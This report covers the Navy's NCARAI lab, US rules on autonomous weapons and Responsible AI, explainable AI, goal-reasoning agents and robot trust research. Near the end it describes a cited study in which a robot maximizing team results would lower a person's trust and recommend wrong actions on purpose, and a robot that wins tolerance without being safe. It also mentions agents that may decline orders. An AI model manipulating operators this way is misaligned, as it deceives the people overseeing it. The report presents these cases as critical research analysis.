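# The Navy's AI research center (NCARAI) and US defense policy on trustworthy and assured AI

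## What is NCARAI, and what do US rules on military AI require?

The Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence (NCARAI) is a branch of the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL), the corporate research laboratory of the Navy and the Marine Corps. Its scientists have studied AI, autonomy and how people work with machines since 1981. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, has written rules for military AI. The main ones are a directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, and five ethical principles, adopted in 2020.

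NCARAI's research and the US rules on military AI share much of their vocabulary, including terms for explanation, human supervision, and evidence that a machine will behave as intended. This overlap alone is little evidence that the research meets the rules' requirements. Even research that does meet them may not have influenced the people who wrote the rules.

### The center and its place in the Navy

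NCARAI does both basic and applied research, and the Naval Research Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence* describes its four sections. Adaptive Systems works on machine learning, mobile robots and autonomous vehicles for land, air and sea. Intelligent Systems mostly does cognitive science, studying how people make procedural errors, pick up a task after an interruption, or work alongside a robot. Interactive Systems builds interfaces that combine speech with gestures and touch screens, and Perceptual Systems works on the sensors and vision algorithms that autonomous vehicles need. Much of the work involves more than one section.

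Some of the center's research is far from ready for use in the fleet. When Alan Schultz directed the center, AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported that most of NRL's AI projects were basic or applied research, and that some would stay in development for 10 to 20 years.

The center is one of six branches of NRL's Information Technology Division. According to the Naval Research Laboratory's *Information Technology*, it gives "consultation and support" to the Navy and DoD. It does not write weapons policy or approve weapons. Other NRL branches also work on assurance. The Center for High Assurance Computer Systems handles formal verification of software, and another branch works on testing complex decision systems.

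The center's name may soon be out of date. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and in October the Navy made the change mandatory, as Simkins reported in *A ‘super’ rebrand* (2026). The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has already become the Super Intelligence Office. The Naval Research Laboratory's *Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence* still used NCARAI's old name in August, and no public announcement of a new one has turned up since the Navy's order. The new term does not change existing AI regulations, as Vincent explained in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

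### Explanation, assurance and trust

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that let a user understand why a system gave an output or took an action. For example, if an uncrewed Navy vessel surveying the mouth of a harbor turns away halfway along its route, the operator on shore will want to know why. The vessel is explainable, at least on this point, if she can find out that its sonar picked up an obstacle missing from the chart.

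Assurance is evidence, from testing, proof or monitoring, that a system will behave as intended under stated conditions. For the survey vessel, it might be a record of several hundred trial runs, in low waves and with no other traffic, in which the vessel kept clear of obstacles. That record would not be evidence of how the vessel would behave in a crowded shipping lane.

Finally, trust is the operator's willingness to rely on the vessel. Researchers call that trust calibrated when it matches the vessel's reliability. If the vessel is reliable in open water but not in heavy traffic, an operator with calibrated trust leaves it alone in open water and takes over when traffic thickens. She trusts it too much if she never takes over, and too little if she steers it by hand all day, which makes its autonomy useless.

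A vessel can have one of the three without the others. For example, it can clearly explain a bad decision, or have an excellent test record but an operator who switches it off the first time it does something unexpected. AFCEA's *Data at the Edge*, for which David Aha spoke as NCARAI's director, treats explanation as only one component of trust, with another being watching the algorithms improve over time.

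### Which weapons Directive 3000.09 covers

The survey vessel would fall outside Directive 3000.09, DoD's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous, as well as cyber capabilities, mines, and munitions that an operator guides by hand. If the vessel carried a gun and had some autonomy in using it, the directive would apply, and the vessel's classification would depend on who picks the target.

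Once activated, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." This includes systems that a person monitors and can stop, which the directive calls operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and home in without anyone steering, as long as a person chose the target. For example, an armed vessel that finds six hostile boats, waits for an officer to choose one and then fires is semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if it chose the boat itself, even with an officer ready to stop it.

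The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may also choose a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla, but not a general class, such as every tank of a given model. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in the law and policy journal Just Security, describes a case where this distinction is hard to apply. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones now search the area for individual tanks, it is hard to argue that a person selected those targets, and it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original strike is accountable for what the drones hit.

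The same hardware can also be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how it is used. Anduril, a defense company, makes drones called Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but an operator makes the final decision to engage, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Just Security argues that this makes a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous by design and procedure. The directive allows for this because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on how DoD intends the weapon to work.

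### Human judgment, testing and interfaces

Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not ban these weapons or require a "human in the loop" in the sense of a person who approves each target.

DoD has deliberately not fixed how much human judgment is appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper describing "appropriate" as "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. Human judgment covers the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. A commander who sends an armed vessel into a closed area for six hours, knowing what it will attack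 and what else is likely to be there, could meet the standard even if nobody approves each shot.

The flexibility makes sense for a rule that has to cover both missile defense and a drone over a city, but it also means that engineers can't test a weapon directly against the phrase. The directive's limited measurable content is in its requirements for testing and interfaces.

Testing must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and that it completes engagements within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and confirm that engineers can reprogram the autonomy software quickly.

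The obligation to test continues after the initial operational tests. The directive describes a weapon in terms of operating states, which are variables that describe its status, and a matrix of how it can move between them. When a software change creates a new state, DoD's director of operational testing can order additional tests of how the weapon behaves in that state, and a change to the matrix may require testing the whole system again. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of what could cause such a change. This is awkward for any system valued for adapting at sea, because the adaptation itself can require new tests.

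The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators". It should make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, report the system's status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Under a separate clause, the weapon's technology and data should be open to inspection and audit, and "explainable by relevant personnel". Read literally, this means that people must be able to explain the technology, so engineers who can account for how a targeting algorithm works might satisfy it even if the weapon never gives its operator a reason for a particular action. This is a weaker requirement than explainable AI in the sense used for the survey vessel.

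DoD counts faulty human-machine interaction as a cause of failure, along with jamming, software errors and enemy decoys. Minimizing failure means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The directive says this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk, since a weapon could do that by never firing.

### Who approves an autonomous weapon

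Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct the first review. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. In the first review, the officials check whether the design permits human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and whether there is a credible test program and a preliminary legal review. In the second, they require results, including a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior, and a monitoring regime for changes in its environment, data and use.

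Four kinds of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend installations or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at materiel (equipment, as opposed to people)
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jamming

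The third exemption matters to a navy with uncrewed ships. A gun on an uncrewed vessel needs no senior review if it shoots down incoming drones while supervised by an operator who can stop it. The same vessel would need both approvals to hunt for targets on its own. All exempt weapons still go through ordinary acquisition and legal review, and the testing rules apply to them too.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress now requires notice of any waiver and, through 2029, an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

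It is not publicly known whether any weapon has passed the review. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorize offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and adds that no reports contradict this. This interpretation goes beyond the text, which sets conditions for approval but does not list which weapons, if any, have met them. Senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States is developing such weapons.

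NRL has no assigned role in this process. A working group supports the reviewers. Its members come from the under secretaries' offices, the general counsel, the testing director, the AI office and the Joint Staff. The Secretary of the Navy must ensure that weapons are designed and tested to the directive's standards and submit them for review. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees priorities for new methods of testing autonomy, and that office is also one of the sponsors of NRL's Information Technology Division. Research could influence the rules through that office, but the sponsorship does not prove that anyone at NCARAI used this route.

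### The AI Ethical Principles and Responsible AI

Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012. The January 2023 revision kept the basic scheme of definitions, human judgment and senior review, and added the working group and the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It also dropped the word "human" from "human operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon, which had little effect because the glossary defines an operator as a person. More significantly, it added a requirement that AI in weapons be consistent with the AI Ethical Principles. The secretary of defense had adopted those principles on February 21, 2020, and they apply to DoD's AI generally, not only to AI in weapons.

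DoD has five ethical principles for AI. AI should be responsible, meaning that DoD's people use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain answerable for what they build and use. It should be equitable, meaning that DoD takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. It should be traceable, so that the relevant staff understand the technology and how DoD developed it, and can audit the methods, data sources and documentation. It should be reliable, with "explicit, well-defined uses", and DoD should test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. Finally, it should be governable, so that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences and people can "disengage or deactivate" it if it behaves in unintended ways.

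The "reliable" principle closely matches assurance as defined above, including the stated conditions. Traceability matches explainability less closely, because good documentation and trained staff could satisfy it without the system explaining a decision. Trust is not one of the principles. It first appeared in a May 2021 memorandum, in which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles and set out six tenets for applying them, including "warfighter trust." DoD called the whole effort Responsible AI, and in June 2022 it published a Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which broke the tenets down into goals and assigned those goals to particular offices.

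Three years after adopting its AI principles, DoD was still deciding how to tell whether a weapon met them. The 2023 directive instructs the research under secretary and the AI office to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles and the pathway.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the emphasis with an AI strategy, a memo to senior Pentagon leaders that set the aim of an "AI-first warfighting force". Shephard Media's *US pledges to become “AI-first warfighting force”* describes one of its projects, Swarm Forge, as a competition to find and scale new ways of fighting with and against AI. The strategy also tied Responsible AI to the use of models without company-imposed limits on lawful military use, such as a ban on using them in fully autonomous weapons. By February the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic were in open dispute over that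 use.

The new condition reflects a different idea of responsibility from the five principles of 2020, because it restrains DoD's suppliers rather than DoD itself. In principle, DoD could follow both by refusing a company's limits and testing the model as strictly as before. But a supplier's limits were also an outside check on DoD, and without them more depends on DoD's own rules and how well it enforces them. For weapons, those rules are still the five principles, which remain part of Directive 3000.09 as long as the 2023 text is in force.

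### The update ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The new version must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and must fit the memorandum's general policy of faster adoption. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) judged that this could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. However, the memorandum doesn't specify whether the update should keep the senior review and the human judgment standard, or whether it should loosen the review or drop the standard.

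The 90 days ended on September 3. As of early December 2026, no updated directive is publicly known. The secretary must tell the congressional defense committees about any change within 30 days, but that notice need not be public, so an unpublished revision is possible. Until an update is published, the 2023 text is the best guide to what the rules require.

In the memorandum, the administration says it wants AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines reliability as performing without failure under given conditions, and robustness as holding up under varied circumstances, including conditions outside those the designers intended. This robustness standard asks for more than the 2020 principle of testing within defined uses. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward a set of objectives, and controllability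 is the ability to monitor and correct the system. The list does not include explainability, though it may be hard to monitor a system well without some of it.

In the memorandum, assurance includes both testing and verification and a guarantee, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. A model could pass every behavioral test without meeting the second requirement. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring interprets this as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

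The passages on research are more relevant to a laboratory. They require agencies to prioritize work on the four qualities, subject to available funding. Within 120 days, the secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence were also to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI in national security. In July the Navy followed with its own data and AI strategy, announced in the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026).

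## How does NCARAI make autonomous systems explain their actions and changes of goal?

NCARAI evaluated other groups' explainable systems for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, and built its own agents that can change their goals during a mission. Users of these systems need different explanations. An analyst using an image classifier wants to know why it gave a particular answer, while the survey vessel's operator would want to know why the vessel's goal had changed.

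### DARPA's Explainable AI program

DARPA ran its Explainable AI program from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the program's software toolkit. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), David Gunning of DARPA and David Aha of NCARAI expect an explainable system to give reasons for its actions, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in the future. The last requirement is the most demanding, because a user can fully understand one decision and still be unable to predict the next.

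The program's three parts were explainable models, interfaces for presenting explanations, and the psychology of explanation. Eleven teams built models and interfaces. Some altered deep neural networks so that they learned features a person could name. A system from Raytheon BBN, for instance, matched individual neurons to concepts, so it could report that a picture showed a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. Other teams used simpler kinds of model from the start, or built an approximate model of a finished black box by experimenting on it. The Palo Alto Research Center's interface drew a simulated drone's flight on a map and divided it into segments that the system could explain one at a time.

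A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied what makes an explanation effective. In the team's model, a good explanation corrects the user's understanding of how the system works (their "mental model"), which improves their performance and helps them judge when to rely on the system.

NRL was the program's independent government evaluator, and other teams developed the explanation methods. NRL, with help from the Florida institute, wrote a framework for the first round of experiments. The developers chose their own test problems and ran the experiments, so that round was less independent than NRL's title suggests.

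The framework compared how people did a task with the explainable system, the same system without explanations, the same system with only partial explanations, and a standard system that could not produce explanations. Switching the explanations off isolates their effect, and comparison with the standard system shows whether the developers gave up accuracy to get them. The teams also measured the quality of the explanations, users' satisfaction, how well users could predict the system, how well they did the task, and whether they knew when to trust the system. A user may like an explanation that misleads her, so these measures can give conflicting results.

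### What the user studies found

The program's user studies had 12,700 participants, Turek reported in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA briefing from July 2021. Researchers guided about 1,900 in person or by video call. The other 10,800 did the experiments alone, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The briefing's references include a report by Aha and two researchers from the company Knexus Research on the first round of studies.

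People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough, probably because checking an explanation takes time and an easy task is quicker to work out directly. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. They could also make performance worse, because interpreting them added to the user's mental load. Turek also noted that measures could change over time, so a single session may be a poor guide to long-term use.

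An experiment at Oregon State University shows how hard it can be to get an explanation right. People watched an agent play a strategy game and tried to understand its decisions. They understood it significantly better than people given no explanation only when they saw both a map of what the agent was attending to and a chart of the rewards it expected, not when they saw just one of these. But their predictions of the agent's next move were highly inconsistent, whichever explanation they got.

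Rutgers University and GE Healthcare had more success with radiologists, using past cases to explain how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. The radiologists were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than the condition itself. This is closer to what a military operator needs, although the operator may have to follow a changing situation rather than a fixed image.

Most of the 12,700 people were unsupervised, and the total pools many different experiments, so it doesn't measure how much a trained operator would gain at sea. But testing explanations on people was a strength of the program. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed more than 18,000 papers and found that researchers often don't test explainable AI on humans. The field also needs standardized metrics, according to Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on a 2025 seminar about evaluating explainable AI.

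### Goal-driven autonomy

DARPA's program dealt mainly with machine-learning systems. NCARAI's own agents mostly use explicit models, plans and rules, and much of its research on them concerns goal reasoning, an agent's ability to examine and change its own goals. An ordinary planner gets a goal from an operator and searches for actions that reach it. If something blocks its plan, it may find another way to reach the same goal, whereas a goal-reasoning agent can choose a different goal.

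Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, identifies two conditions that make it useful for an agent to choose its own goals. The operator is sometimes out of reach, as when an underwater vehicle loses contact for weeks, and nobody can specify the right goal for every situation in advance. If someone could, the agent would only have to look up the goal.

Goal-driven autonomy is the simpler of the group's two models. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is photographing a stretch of coast while its commander is out of radio contact. Its planner starts with the current state, the goal, and a model of how actions and events change the world. From these it produces a series of actions, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, and a matching series of expectations, *χ*₁ to *χ*ₙ, which describe what the aircraft should observe after each action. The agent then repeats four steps as it flies:

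1. **Detect a discrepancy.** After each action, the agent compares its observations with the matching expectation. At the fourth waypoint it expected no radar signals, but its receiver picks up a radar of the kind that guides missiles.
2. **Explain it.** The agent looks for a cause that fits what it has observed. It settles on a missile battery that was missing from its map.
3. **Form a goal.** Given the signal, the explanation and the current state, the agent proposes leaving the battery's range.
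4. **Manage the goals.** The agent ranks the retreat above the survey, keeps the survey for later, and sends the retreat to the planner. If the radar shuts down, it can return to the survey.

"Explain" means something different here than in DARPA's program. The agent's explanation is a hypothesis about the world, which it uses to choose a goal, and the operator may never see it. The hypothesis can also be wrong, for example if the signal came from a friendly ship testing its radar. If the agent saves its hypothesis, an interface can later show the commander why the aircraft turned back.

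NCARAI tested a similar situation with a real 19-kilogram underwater vehicle in the Chesapeake Bay. The vehicle was carrying out a mine-clearing survey when a simulated surface vessel appeared. The agent treated engine noise alone as a discrepancy but did not change its goal. If the vessel also sent out sonar pings, the agent inferred that it was hostile, retreated to a safe point, and resumed the survey once the pings stopped. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all six in the water. However, the water was calm, the intruder was simulated, and the researchers had decided beforehand that retreat was the right response to pings. The trials showed that the four steps can run on a small vehicle's computer, but not that the agent would choose well in a situation its designers had not considered.

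The group also built an agent that relies less on rules written for a particular mission. It scores each possible goal *g* on three motivators: doing what the operator asked, conserving resources and options, and exploring. The score is

$$\text{score}(g)=\sum_m u_m(s)\,f_m(X_g)$$

where $u_m(s)$ is how urgent motivator *m* is in the current state, and $f_m(X_g)$ is how well the states the agent expects to pass through on the way to *g* would satisfy it. For example, the urgency of the operator's requests rises the longer the agent goes without achieving any of them. In a simulated Mars rover task, this agent did about as well as an earlier one with hand-written rules for choosing goals. It could therefore work in more settings, but a commander would find it harder to predict from the formula when it would put off her request to save fuel.

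The underwater agent's goal selection was also limited. Wilson and Aha noted in *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2021) that their earlier models selected one goal at a time in reaction to events and did not use cost estimates when judging a goal's value.

### Goal refinement

Goal-driven autonomy does not explicitly represent the limits on a goal, and it has no way to suspend or revise a goal when the plan for it fails. In 2014 Mark Roberts, Aha and their colleagues introduced a fuller model, the Goal Lifecycle, based on goal refinement. It pairs each goal with a set of constraints and adds detail in stages.

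For the coastal survey, the agent first formulates the goal with its constraints, such as finishing by noon with enough fuel to get home. It selects the goal after checking that the camera works and the tank is full enough. Next it expands the goal into possible plans, perhaps a low, slow route and a high, fast one, each with its own expectations. It commits to the high route, then dispatches it by starting the flight and setting the criteria for judging progress.

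When the radar appears, the agent reevaluates the survey. It can continue if the flight still satisfies the constraints, repair the plan by moving a waypoint, generate new plans, defer the survey, or drop it. A commander who reads "survey deferred, radar at waypoint four" learns more than she would from seeing the aircraft turn around.

One system built on this model, Goal Reasoning with Information Measures (GRIM), makes it particularly easy to see what triggers a change. In a simulated disaster, GRIM directed two vehicles searching an airport and two office buildings for an official. It measured remaining uncertainty as the length of search path still to cover and plotted this against the plan's limits. When the vehicles fell too far behind, GRIM reconsidered the plan or goal, and an operator could see why on the graph. The measure is crude, and Aha acknowledged that the area the sensors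 had covered would be more accurate.

### The Tactical Battle Manager

NCARAI's most ambitious test of goal reasoning was in air combat. It used the Tactical Battle Manager, software that controls uncrewed aircraft as wingmen for a human pilot. The aircraft fight beyond visual range, in engagements that can begin with the two sides more than 100 kilometers apart. NRL worked on the software with Naval Air Systems Command and the Air Force Research Laboratory, under a project sponsored by the Office of the Secretary of Defense (Parry, *NRL's UAV 'Wingman' Technology Used in Air Combat Trials*, 2017).

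The software represents a goal as a list of preferred values for several "desires", such as keeping its aircraft safe or disrupting the enemy's movements. Each desire has a function that scores a situation from 0 to 1. To choose a plan, the software takes tactics from a library, simulates how each would turn out, and picks the one that comes closest to the preferred values. Seven detectors check for surprises, including incoming missiles, low fuel and enemies that have become easy targets. The pilot can change the goal with a command, and the software can also change it on its own.

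Aha told Parry that goal-reasoning agents can select new goals "that are not pre-programmed." This is true in that nobody scripts the sequence of goals in a mission, but air combat experts wrote the rules for when to change goals, and the mission briefing set the priorities. One rule has the agent change its goal if an enemy aircraft turns to attack from within a set distance, and another has it ignore the same turn from farther away. The designers used this expert knowledge partly so that a human teammate would find the software's behavior reasonable and predictable.

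In simulated battles of four aircraft against four, the software won 165 of 200 and lost five against a scripted opponent that former fighter pilots had helped to design. The rest ended without a winner after 20 minutes. The full software also beat a version with five simplified components 127 times and lost to it 50 times. The simplified version still beat the scripted opponent by 133 to 23, so most of the advantage over the script didn't depend on the full versions of those components. The simplified version also kept a simple way of choosing goals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of changing goals.

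The researchers also tested a version with every detector turned off except the one for incoming missiles, which is a more useful comparison for judging predictability. The full version beat this one by 124 to 53 and changed its goals about five times as often. Noticing more surprises seems to have helped the full version win, but a pilot flying alongside it would have had far more changes of goal to follow.

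Fighter pilots also led teams of one to three of these wingmen in a simulator. They reported that the software reduced their workload and helped them complete their missions, and Parry reported that they felt positive about trusting it with an aircraft. These opinions don't show whether the pilots could predict what the wingmen would do. All of these tests were in simulation, and C4ISRNET, a defense technology publication, reported that real-world use was some years away.

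### Is an explanation enough?

Goal reasoning is useful where nobody can list the right goal for every situation, but this also makes it hard to test, because testers can't write down all the correct answers and check the agent against them. They have to choose a sample of situations, and the agent may later meet one unlike any of them. Learning during operations makes testing harder still. Aha accepts much of this objection. He calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained" and wants guarantees that agents will operate correctly with and without an operator.

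The researchers partly address this by limiting what the agent can do. Most goal-reasoning agents depart from orders only when the operator is unavailable, and must still act within the operator's intent, although NCARAI has also studied agents that may decline orders. In one NCARAI design, a goal-reasoning program assigns tasks to a team of vehicles, and other software generates each vehicle's controller from a formal specification. The controller provably follows the specification, which might require an aircraft to return to base when fuel runs low. But the proof depends on the specification's assumptions about the environment, and it covers only how a vehicle pursues a goal, not whether the goal was a good choice.

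The researchers also want agents to be transparent. For a simulated ground vehicle that accompanied a squad, they were adding an interface with icons for the agent's current goal, its reasons for choosing that goal, and what it expected to happen next. Seeing the agent's expectations helps people predict its behavior, which an explanation after the event can't do. But the display has to stay simple because of what DARPA's program found about mental load, and a pilot in combat may have no time to look at it.

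Roberts uses the term "goal provenance" for a record of the data and commitments behind a goal. For the aircraft over the coast, the record could contain the radar signal and when it arrived, the agent's hypothesis about a missile battery, the commander's original order, and the rule that put retreat first. The Goal Lifecycle already stores much of this, including each goal's constraints, chosen plan, expectations and discrepancies.

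Such a record would be more useful to an investigator than an explanation alone. If the radar belonged to a friendly ship, "I retreated from a missile battery" would accurately describe the agent's reasoning but misidentify the radar. With the original signal on file, an investigator could find the mistake. Testers could also check whether the aircraft had turned back because of the radar or because it was low on fuel, then change one input and run the mission again. They could learn more from the same number of trials, but they would still be testing only a sample of the possible situations.

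Anderson, Vattam and Aha wrote in *NI-DiscoverHistory* that reasoning over an ever-growing history becomes impractical for long-running agents. Such an agent might have to summarize or discard old observations, including some that an investigator would later want.

A provenance record also leaves out anything the agent doesn't detect. In one test of goal-driven autonomy on an underwater vehicle, the low-level control software failed to track the vehicle's motion correctly. The vehicle strayed far off course, and the agent received no report of it. A record based on the agent's data would have shown nothing wrong, so testers would have needed to track the vehicle independently to discover the error.

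## How does NCARAI study trust, human supervision and assurance?

An operator following the underwater vehicle's track from outside could have caught the error that the vehicle's own agent missed. Whether she would have caught it depends partly on how much she trusts the machine and how much else she has to watch, and NCARAI has studied both factors. It has also worked with another branch of NRL to look for ways to prove that the software assisting her behaves as intended.

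### How a robot can estimate its operator's trust

"Inverse trust" is a robot's estimate of how far its operator trusts it. Most computational measures of trust instead help a software agent decide how far to trust others. Michael Floyd and Michael Drinkwater of Knexus Research, a Virginia company, developed the idea with Aha at NCARAI. NRL and the Office of Naval Research supported the work.

An operator in the middle of a mission may have no time to answer the robot's questions. Trustworthy behavior is also hard to program in advance, because operators want different things. One may want a ground robot to cross a city quickly, while another wants it to stay well away from obstacles. The first might prefer caution if the robot were carrying hazardous material, and the second might prefer speed in an emergency.

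Earlier studies had found that a robot's performance was the strongest indicator of people's trust in it. Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha (2014), in *Case-Based Behavior Adaptation Using an Inverse Trust Metric*, therefore had the robot keep score of how its commands ended. For the *n* commands it receives between times *A* and *B*, the estimate is

$$\text{Trust}_{A-B}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \times cmd_i$$

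where $cmd_i$ is 1 if the robot completed command *i*, and −1 if it failed or the operator interrupted it. The weight $w_i$, between 0 and 1, reflects how much the outcome matters. An interruption because the robot was slow would count for less than one because it had injured somebody.

In the experiments, a robot whose score reached 5 classified its current behavior as trustworthy and kept it. If the score fell to −5, the robot changed its behavior and started a new count. Between those scores, it continued the same behavior and kept scoring.

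Suppose the survey vessel completes two commands, each with a weight of 1, which brings its score to 2. The operator then interrupts four commands, each with a weight of 0.5, because the vessel is too slow, and the score falls back to 0. If she interrupts five more, each with a weight of 1, because it passes too close to moored boats, the score reaches −5 and the vessel tries something else.

The robot chooses its next behavior through case-based reasoning, which reuses solutions to similar past problems. It records which behaviors earlier operators rejected, how quickly, and which behavior finally worked. If the current operator's rejections resemble an earlier pattern, the robot tries the behavior that worked then. Otherwise, it searches at random, starting near the behavior that lasted longest.

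The researchers tested this on a simulated ground robot driving between two points in a town. The robot could vary its speed from 0.5 to 10 meters per second and its clearance from obstacles from 0.1 to 2 meters, which gave 400 combinations. The operators were computer programs too. The speed-focused one had a 95% chance of interrupting a trip that took more than 15 seconds, but only a 5% chance of interrupting after a collision. The safety-focused one had these percentages reversed, and the balanced one had a 95% chance of interrupting for either fault. Over 500 trials in each condition, the robot had to try far fewer behaviors, on average, when it could draw on past cases:

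| Simulated operator | Random search only | With past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-focused | 20.3 | 1.6 |
| Safety-focused | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Balanced | 27.0 | 1.8 |
| Picked at random | 14.6 | 1.6 |

Early users would bear most of the burden of this learning. Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha, in *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation* (2014), describe a version without past cases, in which the robot's longest search went through 126 behaviors. Each rejected behavior needs at least five interruptions to reach −5, so that search took at least 625 interruptions. The researchers doubted that an operator would keep using a robot that behaved badly for long.

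The same experiment also shows why learning from outcomes can work better than a designer's guess. The speed-focused operator accepted clearances of 0.8 and 1.0 meters but rejected 0.9. At 0.9, the route ran through a gap so tight that the robot had to slow down and missed its deadline. At 0.8 the robot got through easily, and at 1.0 it took a longer but clearer road.

### Winning trust and deserving it

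A robot can gain its operator's trust in this sense without being reliable. The speed-focused operator let most collisions pass, so the robot learned to treat clearances as small as 10 centimeters as trustworthy. If every command has a weight of 1, a robot that always arrives on time but hits something on every trip gains an average of 0.9 points per command with this operator and would reach 5 points after about six trips. The safety-focused operator would interrupt the same robot almost every time.

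The score therefore measures what an operator will tolerate, which is useful for adapting to legitimate preferences, such as how fast to drive, but a poor guide to safety. Even a strict operator would have to object at least five times before the robot changed its behavior, which is far too many if the robot is injuring people. A real system would need fixed safety limits that apply regardless of what the operator tolerates.

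An inattentive operator also looks the same to the robot as a satisfied one. Floyd and colleagues acknowledged that their estimate ignores overtrust, and suggested that the robot could occasionally behave in a way it predicts the operator will reject. If she doesn't interrupt, the robot would warn her that she may be trusting it too much. This might work well in training, but in a busy harbor a deliberate error could cause an accident, and an operator who knew about the tests might mistake a real fault for a test.

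*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a study from outside NRL, describes an experiment in which a robot planned around a person's trust while clearing a table. It moved plastic bottles first and left a wine glass until it estimated that the person trusted it enough. A robot that ignored trust started with the glass, and a person with little initial trust stepped in. The trust-aware robot got to finish the job, but moving bottles safely is weak evidence that it can handle glass.

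A robot may even benefit from being distrusted. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) considers people who do the opposite of what a robot recommends when they don't trust it. A robot that expected this behavior and was designed to maximize only the team's results would deliberately lower the person's trust, then recommend the wrong action so that the person would choose the right one. Adding a reward for gaining trust discouraged this without much loss of performance. But such a reward doesn't make the trust accurate, because calibrated trust requires the operator to learn about the robot's failures as well as its successes.

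The NCARAI group later let operators give the robot explicit feedback and had the robot explain its changes in behavior. Both additions make it easier to tell whether an operator is dissatisfied or has only changed her plans. Under the original score, a change of plans counts against the robot.

### Predicting when an operator will miss something

An operator may also be silent because he or she is looking at something else. Greg Trafton and Leonard Breslow of NCARAI studied this problem with Daniel Gartenberg of George Mason University and Malcolm McCurry, a contractor. They focused on supervisory control, where one person oversees several automated systems and intervenes when needed.

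Earlier researchers had estimated "fan-out", the largest number of vehicles one person can manage. If each vehicle needs 20 seconds of attention and can then run alone for 80 seconds, an operator can in principle rotate among five. She will manage fewer, because she also loses time noticing which vehicle needs attention and dealing with others in the queue.

Fan-out helps a planner decide how many vehicles to assign, but the workload changes from minute to minute. Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Operator Overload*, adapted it to predict, during a mission, when an operator would fail to keep a drone out of danger. The model used three predictors:

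- how long the operator took to look at the objects involved in the threat
- how many times her eyes rested on irrelevant objects
- how much time there was between the drone's path first crossing a hazard and the drone reaching it

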